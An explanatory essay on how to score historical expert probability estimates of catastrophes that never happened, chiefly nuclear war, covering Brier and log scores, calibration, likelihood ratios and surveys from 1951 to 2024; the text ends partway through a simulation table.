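# Scoring historical expert estimates of catastrophe that never happened

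## What it means to score a probability

A catastrophe estimate is the probability someone gives that a particular disaster will happen within a set time. Presidents, scientists and expert panels have made such estimates, most famously about nuclear war, and many of the disasters never happened. This looks like evidence against the people who gave high probabilities, but its strength depends on what a probability means and how it is scored against the outcome.

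The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 shows why it is hard to score a probability. The United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and after thirteen days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even, as the political scientist Graham Allison recounts in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50* (2012). Allison thinks nothing learned since then should lower that estimate. Kennedy's treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, remembered the risk as about zero, according to Joseph Nye's column in The Moscow Times, also titled *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50* (2012). The peaceful outcome is consistent with both estimates, since even Kennedy's made peace at least as likely as war. So it is unclear whether Kennedy was wrong, or what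 it would mean for his estimate to be wrong.

### What a probability forecast asserts

A forecast that it will rain tomorrow can be marked right or wrong once the day is over, but a forecast of a 30% chance of rain allows for both results, and people disagree about what the number means. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) recounts a survey that asked pedestrians in five cities to explain such a forecast. Some thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain, others thought that the number described how much rain would fall, and a woman in Berlin said that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black. Meteorologists mean that at least a trace of rain follows on three in ten days with conditions like today's.

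The meteorologists' reading works only when there are many similar days. President Barack Obama had no comparable set of events when he described the raid on Osama bin Laden's hideout as "a 55/45 situation", another of Dawid's examples. The most natural reading for a one-off event is a personal probability, meaning the odds at which the forecaster would be willing to bet, given what he knows. Kennedy's estimate seems to be a personal probability too.

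Philosophers and statisticians have not settled how much anyone can learn from a single probability. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, treats every probability as the output of a method that picks out some features of a situation and turns them into a number. The difference between 0.6 and 0.9 is then a difference across sets of events, since one expects about 60 of 100 events to happen at 0.6 and about 90 of 100 at 0.9. *Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* defends the opposite view, that every probability concerns a single case at the moment someone uses it. A patient deciding about an operation cares about her own operation, and a frequency over thousands of patients matters to her only through what it lets her expect from hers. This seems right about how people use probabilities, but it provides no way to check the number afterwards.

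Under any interpretation of probability, nobody can score a forecast until its event is clearly defined. A rain forecaster, for example, has to say whether a trace counts. Participants' remarks about the danger of the Cuban Missile Crisis are much more ambiguous. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a Stanford University course handout by Professor Hellman, notes that these remarks could refer to a conventional war between the superpowers or to a full-scale nuclear one, and that they do not specifically mention the first use of a nuclear weapon.

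### Chance per crisis, per year and per period

Kennedy's figure was a chance per crisis. Other forecasters give a chance per year, decade or century, so estimates that agree can look far apart. Stanford University's handout tells students to ask for the annual probability of nuclear war, because the probability grows with the length of the period. A chance of 0.1% a year comes to roughly 1% over ten years and 10% over a hundred.

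To convert exactly, let *p* be the chance in one year and *T* the number of years. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − *p*. If the years are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *T* times. The remainder is the cumulative probability, the chance of at least one occurrence over the whole period:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^T

If the chance of a war is 1% a year, the chance of at least one war in 100 years is 63.4%, because the chance of none is 0.99^100, or 0.366. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use this example in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* and describe two shortcuts that people take instead. Some add up the hundred chances and get 100%, which is too high because the sum counts a century with two wars twice. Others average them and get 1%, which is the chance for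 only a single year.

The formula works for crises as well as years. Three crises, each with a one-in-three chance of war, give a 70% chance of at least one war. Multiplying the chance of war in a crisis by the chance of a crisis in a year gives the annual chance of war. Stanford University's handout puts the chance of a major crisis over Cuba at about 2% a year. At one in three per crisis, the chance of war from Cuban crises alone is 0.67% a year, or about 28% over fifty years. An expert could therefore express the same opinion as "one in three" per crisis, "less than one in a hundred" per year, or "more than one in four" over fifty years. The formula can also convert the probability for a longer period into an annual one, so an even chance over ten years corresponds to about 6.7% a year.

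This arithmetic assumes a constant hazard rate, the chance per year that the event happens given that it has not happened yet. If the rate changes in a known way, one multiplies together each year's chance that the event does not happen and subtracts the product from 1. Uncertainty about the rate is harder to handle. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% a year. Her chance for the first year is still 1%. Over a century, though, the low rate gives 9.5% and the high rate 85.3%. Their average is about 47%, well below the 63.4% that a known, constant rate of 1% gives. So a forecaster who says 1% for next year and 47% for the century is not necessarily making a mistake.

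### Scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Scores are averaged over many forecasts.

Glenn Brier designed the score at the US Weather Bureau because forecasters were tempted to forecast whatever would score well instead of what they thought would happen. His version, set out in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score. In his sample of ten forecasts, it rained three times. When halved to match the definition above, the forecasts' average score was 0.095, against 0.21 for someone who said 30% every time, and the difference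 measures skill at telling wet days from dry ones.

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it does not. The log score penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. If the forecaster says 99% and the day is dry, the Brier score is 0.98, twice as bad as for the 70% forecast, while the log score is 4.6, nearly four times as bad. If she says 100%, the log score is infinite. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score to rate its users, and its rival Metaculus uses the log score. It is worth checking the sign before comparing published scores, because some statisticians reverse it so that higher is better.

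Brier and log scores are both proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating what she believes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general theory. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.30 if she says 100%, and 0.25 if she says 50%. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without the square, is not a proper scoring rule. Under that rule, she expects 0.42 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%, so she does best by exaggerating.

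A proper scoring rule can keep a forecaster honest only if she knows that someone will apply it. Kennedy made his estimate after the crisis, as Allison said in a KUNC radio interview, *Lessons from the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), and nobody was scoring it. The meteorologist Allan Murphy, in *What is a good forecast?* (1993), calls the match between what forecasters say and what they judge "consistency", and outsiders can seldom check it.

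There is some algebra behind the Brier score that explains both its appeal and its weakness. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, her expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is her error, and the second is luck, which no forecaster can reduce. On any single day, the luck is much larger than the error. If the true chance of rain is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected advantage of 0.01 a day over one who says 60%, but scores 0.13 worse on a dry day. If the days are independent, it takes about 340 of them for the expected advantage to reach twice its standard error. A weather service has that many days within a year, but there have been far fewer crises like the Cuban missile crisis.

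### Calibration and the likelihood ratio

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many forecasts. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which they gave a 30% chance of rain. Brier also published a calibration check of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters said 80% or more, it rained only about half the time, so they were overconfident about rain. But it still rained far more often on those occasions than when they said less than 20%.

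Good calibration is not enough. Dawid observes that in a place where it rains on half of all days, someone who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated, and so is someone with a crystal ball who says 0% or 100% and is always right. According to *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021), forecasts should therefore also be sharp, meaning as close to 0 or 1 as the information allows. Höltgen uses a looser form of calibration that suits rare events better. It compares the sum of the probabilities in a set, whether or not they are equal, with the number of events that happened. For example, ten unrelated warnings at 20% each should be followed by about two disasters.

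Even a single outcome provides some information through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a 70% chance, another gives it 20%, and the day is dry. The first gave dryness a probability of 0.3 and the second 0.8, so the dry day favours the second by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7 to 1. Someone who had trusted both equally should now put about 73% on the second being the right one of the two. The log score carries the same information, since the difference between the forecasters' log scores (1.20 − 0.22 = 0.98) is the natural logarithm of 2.7. The likelihood ratio only compares the forecasters, so it cannot show that either was any good.

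### Four meanings of "a good estimate"

People who argue over whether an estimate was good often have different standards in mind. One standard is how close the estimate was to the true chance. The expected Brier score is lowest for a forecaster who states the true probability of each event, and *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) gives this as a reason for using the score. The idea of a true chance is clear enough for a die, but it is doubtful that a crisis has a single true chance. Dawid notes that even a coin toss might become perfectly predictable given enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air, and its chance would then be 0 or 1. He suspects that nobody means anything that deep by "risk", but there is no agreed level of detail at which to stop. A "true chance" has to be a chance given some body of information, which someone has to specify.

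Calibration avoids that problem because it compares forecasts with outcomes over many cases, without relying on true chances. But it requires those many cases, and Höltgen concedes that calibration is too much to hope for with only a few predictions about grave events. A forecaster's good record elsewhere still gives a weak reason to trust her on a single case.

An estimate can also be good because the forecaster reasoned well from the evidence then available. Such an estimate may still be far from the true chance, and poor reasoning may produce a closer one. Allison writes that the Soviet Union had about 100 tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, which the local commander could have launched without further codes from Moscow. Washington did not know this, so an adviser who reasoned impeccably in October 1962 could have given too low an estimate, while a colleague who panicked came closer to the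 true chance.

People find it hard to judge reasoning separately from its result, even when they try. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and money gambles, along with their outcomes. The students knew everything relevant that the decision maker had known, yet they rated the thinking as better when the result was good. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found the bias again.

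Finally, an estimate can be useful for the decision at hand, but a more accurate estimate is not always more useful. Suppose a couple can hire a marquee for $100 and will lose $1,000 if it rains on their party without one. They should hire it whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. If the true chance is 12%, a forecast of 9% leads them to the wrong choice, even though it is much more accurate than a forecast of 40%, which leads them to the right one. Murphy found that the relation between a weather forecast's quality and its value to users is not linear, and that value may not even rise with quality.

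A further complication with catastrophes is that the person who estimates the chance may also be able to change it. According to Nye in The Moscow Times, fear of losing control weighed heavily on Kennedy and made him more prudent than some of his advisers wanted. If a strong sense of the danger made him careful, it was useful partly because it lowered the risk. The peace that followed is then better evidence about the chance of war under a frightened president than under one who shared Dillon's view.

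## What experts said about nuclear war

Kennedy's "between one in three and even" is probably the most quoted estimate of a catastrophe's likelihood, but it comes secondhand. Theodore Sorensen, his speechwriter and adviser, published it in the memoir *Kennedy* in 1965, two years after the president's death. According to Sorensen, Kennedy said after the Cuban missile crisis that these had seemed to him at the time to be the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war. Later versions simplify this account. Allison presents the odds as what Kennedy thought during the standoff about "escalation to war", and doesn't specify which side would escalate.

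Sorensen was not a neutral witness. Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, counts Sorensen's book among the memoirs that portrayed the crisis as a triumph. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement, and the memoirs by his circle concealed the deal, which stayed secret for about 25 years. Sorensen may still have reported the odds faithfully, but the number depends on his account, and high odds make a better story about a president who avoided war.

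McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought the danger was much smaller. Later writers usually quote his estimate as up to one in a hundred, citing his history of nuclear decisions, *Danger and Survival* (1988). Both numbers could be right if Bundy meant nuclear war, Kennedy meant any war with the Soviet Union, and only one such war in 30 to 50 would have turned nuclear. That proportion looks far too low given the tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, so the two men probably disagreed. Both already knew that the crisis had ended peacefully, so they were judging a past danger rather than forecasting.

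In December 1960 the English novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years at the most, and he called this "not a risk but a certainty". He was describing one side of a choice, in which there was no agreement on nuclear tests, the arms race sped up and more countries joined it. People who quote him as a failed prophet often leave this out. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and the superpowers went on building, but in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed to stop all tests except those underground. Whether Snow was wrong depends on whether his conditions were met, which is a matter of opinion.

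### "Serious possibility"

Most official warnings give no numerical probability. In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate, NIE 29-51, on whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia, a communist state that had broken with Moscow. They concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility", and their follow-up in May, *NIE 29 1* (1951), repeated the phrase, but no attack came.

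This warning was about a conventional invasion, but it belongs with the nuclear estimates because Sherman Kent, one of the people responsible for it, later found out what odds his colleagues had meant. Kent recalled in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him, a few days after the warning, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman had taken it to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their private odds ran from 20% to 80%. No attack came, so the most sceptical colleague gets a Brier score of 0.04, Kent 0.42 and the most alarmed 0.64.

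People still interpreted "serious possibility" differently. In the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, a survey of what such wording meant to people who wrote and read it, the most common interpretation was 60% among analysts and 70% among policy officials, but only about half of each group came within ten points of the common answer. They agreed more on "better than even chance", which 78% of analysts and 87% of policy officials put within ten points of 60%. According to *On the Accuracy*, a CIA paper about checking old estimates, writing that something "is possible" or "may be" true makes no judgment of probability.

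Kennedy had misread a vague estimate before the missile crisis. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of working, but told him in writing that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took as favourable. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount this episode in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and test whether vagueness generally makes forecasts less accurate. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded them into the coarse categories that such phrases express. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. So analysts who don't state their numbers seem to withhold useful information, and they also make their estimates impossible to score.

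### The RAND panel

In 1963 the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that did much of its work for the US military, set out to collect numerical estimates from a group of experts. Gordon and Helmer (1964) describe the result in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. The study used the Delphi technique, in which experts never meet and each fills in a questionnaire alone. The organisers send back the median answer and the range that contains the middle half of the answers, often with the reasons that dissenters gave. Participants can then revise their answers. The technique is meant to let people learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most eminent or persuasive.

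Six panels, on subjects from population to space travel, each received four questionnaires about two months apart. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 took part. Half of these were RAND staff or consultants. The 82 included 20 engineers, nine social scientists and one military officer. The science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were among the outsiders who let RAND publish their names. Probably few of the panelists were experts on how wars start.

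The panel on preventing war estimated the probability of "another major war" twice, with 18 replies in June 1963 and 17 in January 1964. The median estimate for the next ten years was 10% both times, but the middle half of the estimates shifted lower. Among those who answered both times, nobody raised their ten-year estimate, and the median reduction was a fifth of the original estimate. Gordon and Helmer attributed the reductions to events in the intervening seven months, including the test ban treaty. More than half of the panel's participants answered only one of the four questionnaires, so the two medians come from rather different groups.

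Gordon and Helmer give inconsistent figures for the chance of a major war within 25 years. Their summary gives a median of 25%, while their later comments give 20%. The lower figure fits better with the rest of the report, where they put the chance of reaching 1984 without a third world war at 80 to 85%. At a constant hazard rate, a 20% chance of war over 25 years implies an 84% chance of twenty years without one, and a 25% chance implies 79%.

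The panel also estimated how such a war would begin if one occurred. On average, its members gave 45% to the escalation of a political crisis, 37% to the escalation of a smaller war already under way, 11% to inadvertence, and 7% to a surprise attack during a period of calm. They were writing within fifteen months of the Cuban missile crisis, which probably influenced the first figure.

The report's most hopeful claim is that "appropriate policy measures" could raise the chance of no world war by 1984 to 95%. The panel had proposed 42 measures, such as stronger conventional forces in the West and more secure command of nuclear weapons. Gordon and Helmer asked each member how far the danger would fall if governments vigorously pursued the measures that member favoured. The group's median probability of war within 25 years then dropped by 70%, from 20% to about 6%, which corresponds to roughly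 a 95% chance of peace over twenty years. But when Gordon and Helmer calculated each member's own reduction for the 25-year period, the median was only 33%, which would bring the chance of peace until 1984 to about 89%. Each member had also imagined a different programme, so the 95% did not describe the effect of any single one.

Gordon and Helmer admit that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous. One example is "major war", which need not mean a nuclear war. The panel listed the escalation of a "minor war" as one possible cause, and the report elsewhere mentions a third world war, so the natural reading is a war between the great powers. No such war occurred within either period. However, a participant who would have counted Vietnam as a major war was forecasting something that did happen.

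### Surveys since 2005

Later surveys defined the event more carefully, but people who summarized them introduced new confusions. Senator Richard Lugar, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked specialists in security and the spread of weapons for probability estimates, which he published in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005). His nuclear question covered an attack on a city or other target anywhere in the world. The median answer was 10% for the next five years and 20% for the next ten, according to the extracts in the Acronym Institute's *29% probability of nuclear attack in the next ten years* (2005). The means were higher, at 16.4% and about 29%.

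A minority of high answers pulled the means up. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) reports an unusual number of replies between 50 and 59%. People sometimes say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea. If some of Lugar's experts did so, part of the gap between mean and median reflects ignorance rather than alarm.

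Lugar's press release, preserved in beSpacific's *Lugar Releases New Report on WMD Threats and Responses*, and the news agency AFP's *Survey Of Weapons Experts Finds Sharp Rise In Chance Of Nuclear Attack* (2005) both led with the mean. Fox News' *Study 50 Percent Chance of WMD Attack* got its headline figure by combining nuclear weapons with biological, chemical and radiological ones. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) has collected later citations of the survey. One of them, a 2005 paper by Edieal Pinker, also changed the event, giving 29.2% as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States.

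Ten years after Lugar, the think tank Project for the Study of the 21st Century (PS21) polled 50 national security experts about a far more extreme event, a nuclear conflict that kills more people than the Second World War. In its announcement, PS21 (2015) gave the average answer as 6.8% for the next 20 years. PS21 does not use "average" reliably, though. Its *Is the Risk of Nuclear War Rising?* (2015) gives the average chance of a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as 9%, which is roughly midway between the mean answer of 12.3% and the median of 6.5%.

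The largest survey is by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 domain experts for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. They put the same question to 41 superforecasters, people who had proven accurate in short-range forecasting tournaments. The median was 5% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters, while a sample of the American public said 10%. The median expert or superforecaster spent nine hours on two questionnaires and wrote around 4,200 words of explanation. Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

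The more worried experts tended to mention current wars, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decay of arms control treaties, while the less worried pointed to the long success of deterrence and assumed that most nuclear states would act rationally. The experts also gave a median probability of 25% to China invading Taiwan by 2030, and the same to Iran acquiring nuclear weapons by then. They thought the first would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe and the second would raise it by half. The 2030 forecasts will allow a partial check on the experts' judgment long before 2045.

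Williams and colleagues also review earlier surveys, including those that Philip Tetlock ran in 1988 and 1997. They give two different time horizons for the PS21 survey, and neither matches the 20 years that PS21 used. Their text reports a median of 5% over 25 years, while their table reports a median of 6.8% for a period ending in 2030, which works out to 0.45% a year. Over 20 years, 6.8% works out to 0.35% a year. They also count 79 experts in the Lugar survey, where AFP reported 85, perhaps because some people skipped the nuclear question.

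### Which estimates can be scored

The table lists these estimates, each converted to a constant annual rate. For the Cuban missile crisis estimates, the conversion uses the Stanford handout's figure of a 2% chance per year of such a crisis. The last column gives a Brier score where one can be calculated.

| Who and when | Event | Period | Probability | Annual rate | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
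| US intelligence agencies, March 1951 | Invasion of Yugoslavia | Rest of 1951 | "Serious possibility"; privately 20–80% | 25–87% | Only on the private odds: 0.04 to 0.64 |
| C. P. Snow, December 1960 | Some nuclear bombs go off, if the arms race goes unchecked | 10 years | "Certainty" | 37%, if this means 99% | Only if his condition held: 0.98 at 99% |
| Kennedy, after October 1962; published 1965 | Soviet Union goes to war over Cuba | One crisis | 33–50% | 0.7–1% | Not as a forecast |
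| Bundy, 1988, as later writers quote him | Nuclear war over Cuba | One crisis | Up to 1% | Up to 0.02% | Not as a forecast |
| Gordon and Helmer's panel, January 1964 | Another major war | 10 years; 25 years | Median 10%; 20% | 1.0%; 0.9% | Yes, if it means a world war: 0.01; 0.04 |
| Lugar's experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack anywhere | 5 years; 10 years | Median 10%; 20% | 2.1%; 2.2% | Yes: 0.01; 0.04 |
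| PS21's experts, 2015 | Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War | 20 years | Mean 6.8% | 0.35% | In 2035 |
| Williams and colleagues' experts, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill 10 million people | Before 2045 | Median 5% | 0.25% | By 2045 |
| Williams and colleagues' superforecasters, 2024 | The same | Before 2045 | Median 1% | 0.05% | By 2045 |

Only the RAND and Lugar panels gave a probability in advance for a reasonably clear event whose deadline has passed. Both said 20% and neither event happened, so their Brier scores are identical. But the score doesn't account for how long a forecast runs, and the Lugar panel's 20% over ten years implies about two and a half times as much danger per year as the RAND panel's 20% over 25 years. The Lugar panel was also forecasting a much smaller event, since a single bomb anywhere would have counted.

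Differences of this sort make it hard to say how far the experts disagreed. Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, observes that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war vary widely, but much of the spread in the table arises because the estimates are for different events. The clearest disagreement is between experts and superforecasters in 2024, because both groups answered the same question. Even the superforecasters look inconsistent across surveys. In a 2022 tournament that Williams and colleagues summarize, another sample of them gave a median probability of 1.8% that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, or 0.06% a year. That is slightly more than the 2024 group gave to a catastrophe one eightieth the size. Different people took part at different times, but the larger catastrophe cannot be more likely, because any event that kills that many people also counts as the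 smaller one. At probabilities this low, the medians may be accurate only to within a factor of about two at best.

Many famous warnings are missing from the table because they have no deadline. President Jimmy Carter said in his farewell address in January 1981 that it might be only a matter of time before madness or miscalculation let loose the nuclear arsenals, which no number of peaceful years could contradict. The Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has moved towards and away from midnight since 1947, has no probability or time period attached. Hellman avoids this problem in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* by giving his estimate as a yearly probability, about 1%.

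Some speakers also had aims other than accuracy. Snow wanted his audience to press for arms control. Lugar, who had spent years promoting programmes to secure Soviet weapons, told AFP he hoped his survey would contribute to discussion of how to strengthen such efforts. Gordon and Helmer call even a 20% chance of war "clearly intolerable" and then turn immediately to the need for prevention. People who want action have a reason to round up their estimates, or to speak of certainty when they believe the risk is only substantial. Nobody was scoring these estimates, which might have discouraged exaggeration, though it would be unfair to assume that any of them exaggerated.

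Most opinions about nuclear war were never recorded, and this is the hardest limitation to correct. Specialists have usually avoided putting numbers on the risk, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) gives a good reason: nuclear weapons have been used in only one war. Military analysts of the 1960s did calculate probabilities, but the examples in the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) concern what would happen after missiles were launched, such as the chance of destroying a missile silo. In 1960, there was little reason for an official who thought war very unlikely to announce a figure, or for a newspaper to print one.

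Of the recorded estimates, people repeat the striking ones. Kennedy's one in three appears in many books, while few readers have heard of Dillon's estimate of about zero, although both men were in the same meetings. Anyone who collected famous quotations would conclude that experts in the early 1960s thought war was about as likely as not, or certain. But the median estimate of the RAND panel, which counted the unalarmed experts equally, was 10% over a decade.

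## What one nonoccurrence can show

We can see how far the peaceful ending of the missile crisis could count for or against Kennedy, Bundy and Dillon by assuming that each wrote down the chance of war during the crisis and that all three meant the same war. They did neither, but if they had done both, their scores would have been as follows, with lower scores better.

| Estimate of the chance of war | Brier score | Log score |
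|---|---|---|
| 0 (roughly Dillon's) | 0 | 0 |
| 1/100 (the top of Bundy's range) | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 1/3 (Kennedy's lower figure) | 0.111 | 0.405 |
| 1/2 (Kennedy's higher figure) | 0.25 | 0.693 |

Bundy gave peace a probability of 0.99 and Kennedy gave it 0.67 or 0.5, so the likelihood ratio in Bundy's favour is only 1.5 or 2 to 1. This ratio is a better guide than a comparison of their Brier or log scores. Kennedy scores badly, and even his lower estimate of the risk of war gets a Brier score about 1,100 times Bundy's and a log score 40 times Bundy's. Those multiples are misleading because Bundy's scores are so close to zero that almost any other score is many times larger. A reader who began at even odds between the two men should end at about 60% to 66% for Bundy. A reader who trusted Kennedy more, and began at 20% for Bundy, should move to between 27% and 33%.

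Other evidence can easily outweigh a ratio that small. Allison writes that the United States had scheduled an air strike and invasion for the third week of the confrontation, and that these would probably have triggered a nuclear response against American ships and troops. Anyone who finds that convincing may still reasonably favor Kennedy's estimate.

A war would have been much stronger evidence. War was 33 to 50 times as probable on Kennedy's figures as on Bundy's, so the reader who began at even odds would have ended 97% or 98% confident in Kennedy's estimate. Before the crisis ended, using Kennedy's lower figure, she should have expected a 17% chance of her confidence rising to 97% and an 83% chance of it falling to 40%. Weighted by their chances, the two results must average out to the 50% she started with. Because peace was more likely than war on both men's estimates, it could shift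 her opinion only a little.

When an event doesn't occur, a forecaster who gave it a probability of *p* can lose to a rival by at most 1/(1 − *p*) to 1, which is the ratio if the rival said zero. That limit is 1.5 to 1 for a forecast of one in three and 10 to 1 for a forecast of 90%. A forecaster can lose by 20 to 1 on a single nonoccurrence only if she said at least 95%. If C. P. Snow's "certainty" meant 99%, and if his conditions held, the outcome favoured by 90 to 1 anyone who had said 10%.

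### Why zero always wins

When the event does not happen, the Brier score is *p*² and the log score is −ln(1 − *p*). Both rise with *p*, so forecasters are ranked from the lowest forecast to the highest, with a forecast of zero first. The ranking would be the same whether the danger had been negligible or extreme. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, describes the same effect in a supermarket. If a product does not sell on a given day, the forecast for it was inevitably too high, because nobody predicts negative sales.

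Proper scoring rules do not remove this problem, because they favor honest forecasts only on average. Suppose the true chance of an event is 30%. A forecaster who says 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, against 0.30 for one who says zero (lower is better). But 70% of the time the event does not happen, and the second forecaster gets the better score, 0 against 0.09. If the event happens, he gets the worst possible score, 1, against 0.49.

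Over repeated cases, the honest forecaster's total score is better than that of someone who always says zero when the event has happened more than half as often as she predicted. If the true chance is 30% and there are ten independent cases, she needs at least two occurrences to be ahead, which happens about 85% of the time. Her advantage takes much longer to show when events are rarer. If the true chance of war is 1% per crisis, a forecaster who always says zero is more likely than not to be ahead until the 69th crisis.

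A forecaster who says zero risks an infinite log score, but he can avoid that by saying 1% instead. If the true chance is 30%, his expected log score is then 1.39, against 0.61 for a forecaster who says 30%. He still gets the better score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 70% of the time.

### How many peaceful crises it would take

Likelihood ratios from independent events multiply, so a run of peaceful crises could eventually settle the dispute between Kennedy and Bundy. Take 20 to 1 as a reasonable standard, since it would move a reader from even odds to 95%. The number of crises needed, *n*, is the smallest for which

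((1 − low estimate) / (1 − high estimate))^n ≥ 20

Eight peaceful crises in a row would have a 92% chance if Bundy's estimate of 1% was right and a 4% chance if Kennedy's estimate of one in three was right. Each peaceful crisis favors Bundy's estimate by a ratio of 1.485, so eight favor it by about 24 to 1. When 1% is compared with an even chance, five peaceful crises are enough to pass that ratio.

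The number of peaceful crises needed to separate two estimates rises quickly as the estimates get closer. It takes 32 to separate 1% from 10%, 296 to separate 1% from 2%, and 299 to separate 1% from zero. Every superpower crisis in two experts' lifetimes could therefore end peacefully without showing them much about whether war was very unlikely, as one believed, or impossible, as the other did.

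These numbers are minimums because real crises are not independent. The same leaders may handle several of them, and people badly frightened by one crisis may behave differently in the next. If one cautious president got through eight crises, we would learn more about him than about the chance of war under his successor. Someone also has to decide what counts as a crisis, preferably without looking at how each one ended.

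### A hundred experts and one outcome

Asking more people does not create more outcomes. If a hundred experts had each given war a one-in-three chance in 1962, each would have a Brier score of 0.111. If war had come, they would all have scored 0.444. The group's average therefore depends on that one outcome as much as a single expert's score does. Anyone who treated the hundred scores as separate tests would multiply 1.485 by itself a hundred times and wrongly conclude that the evidence favored Bundy's estimate by more than a hundred quadrillion to one.

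In a 2024 survey, the median expert gave a 5% chance of nuclear catastrophe before 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. If no such catastrophe happens, the likelihood ratio in favour of the superforecasters' median will be 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04 to 1. Surveying 11,000 experts would give the same ratio if the medians were the same.

Asking more experts can still improve the estimate itself. According to Tetlock and colleagues, averaging works well when forecasters have roughly the same information and make random errors in turning it into numbers. When they have different information, averaging wastes some of it. Dawid points out that even when all the experts give the same figure, the right combined figure may be different. Suppose two advisers each start at a 10% chance of war, read a secret report, and raise their estimate to one in three. If the two reports are independent evidence,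 someone who learns both estimates should put the chance at 69%. If both advisers read the same report, she should put it at one in three.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Adding more predicted disasters that never came, and checking what probabilities people had given them, would distort the result because the cases would be chosen by their outcome. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) studies the opposite habit of checking forecasts only after a catastrophe. If forecasters face scrutiny only then, their safest policy is to predict catastrophe all the time. For example, after the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy killed 309 people, prosecutors tried a group of seismologists for failing to warn the public. In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison each. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but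 upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulation of 10,000 numbers. Each number is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part with twice the variance. A "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts it. A second forecaster knows only the long-run average and forecasts it every time. An "extremist" also knows the predictable part but adds 2.5 to it, which is two and a half times the standard deviation of the numbers.

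| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

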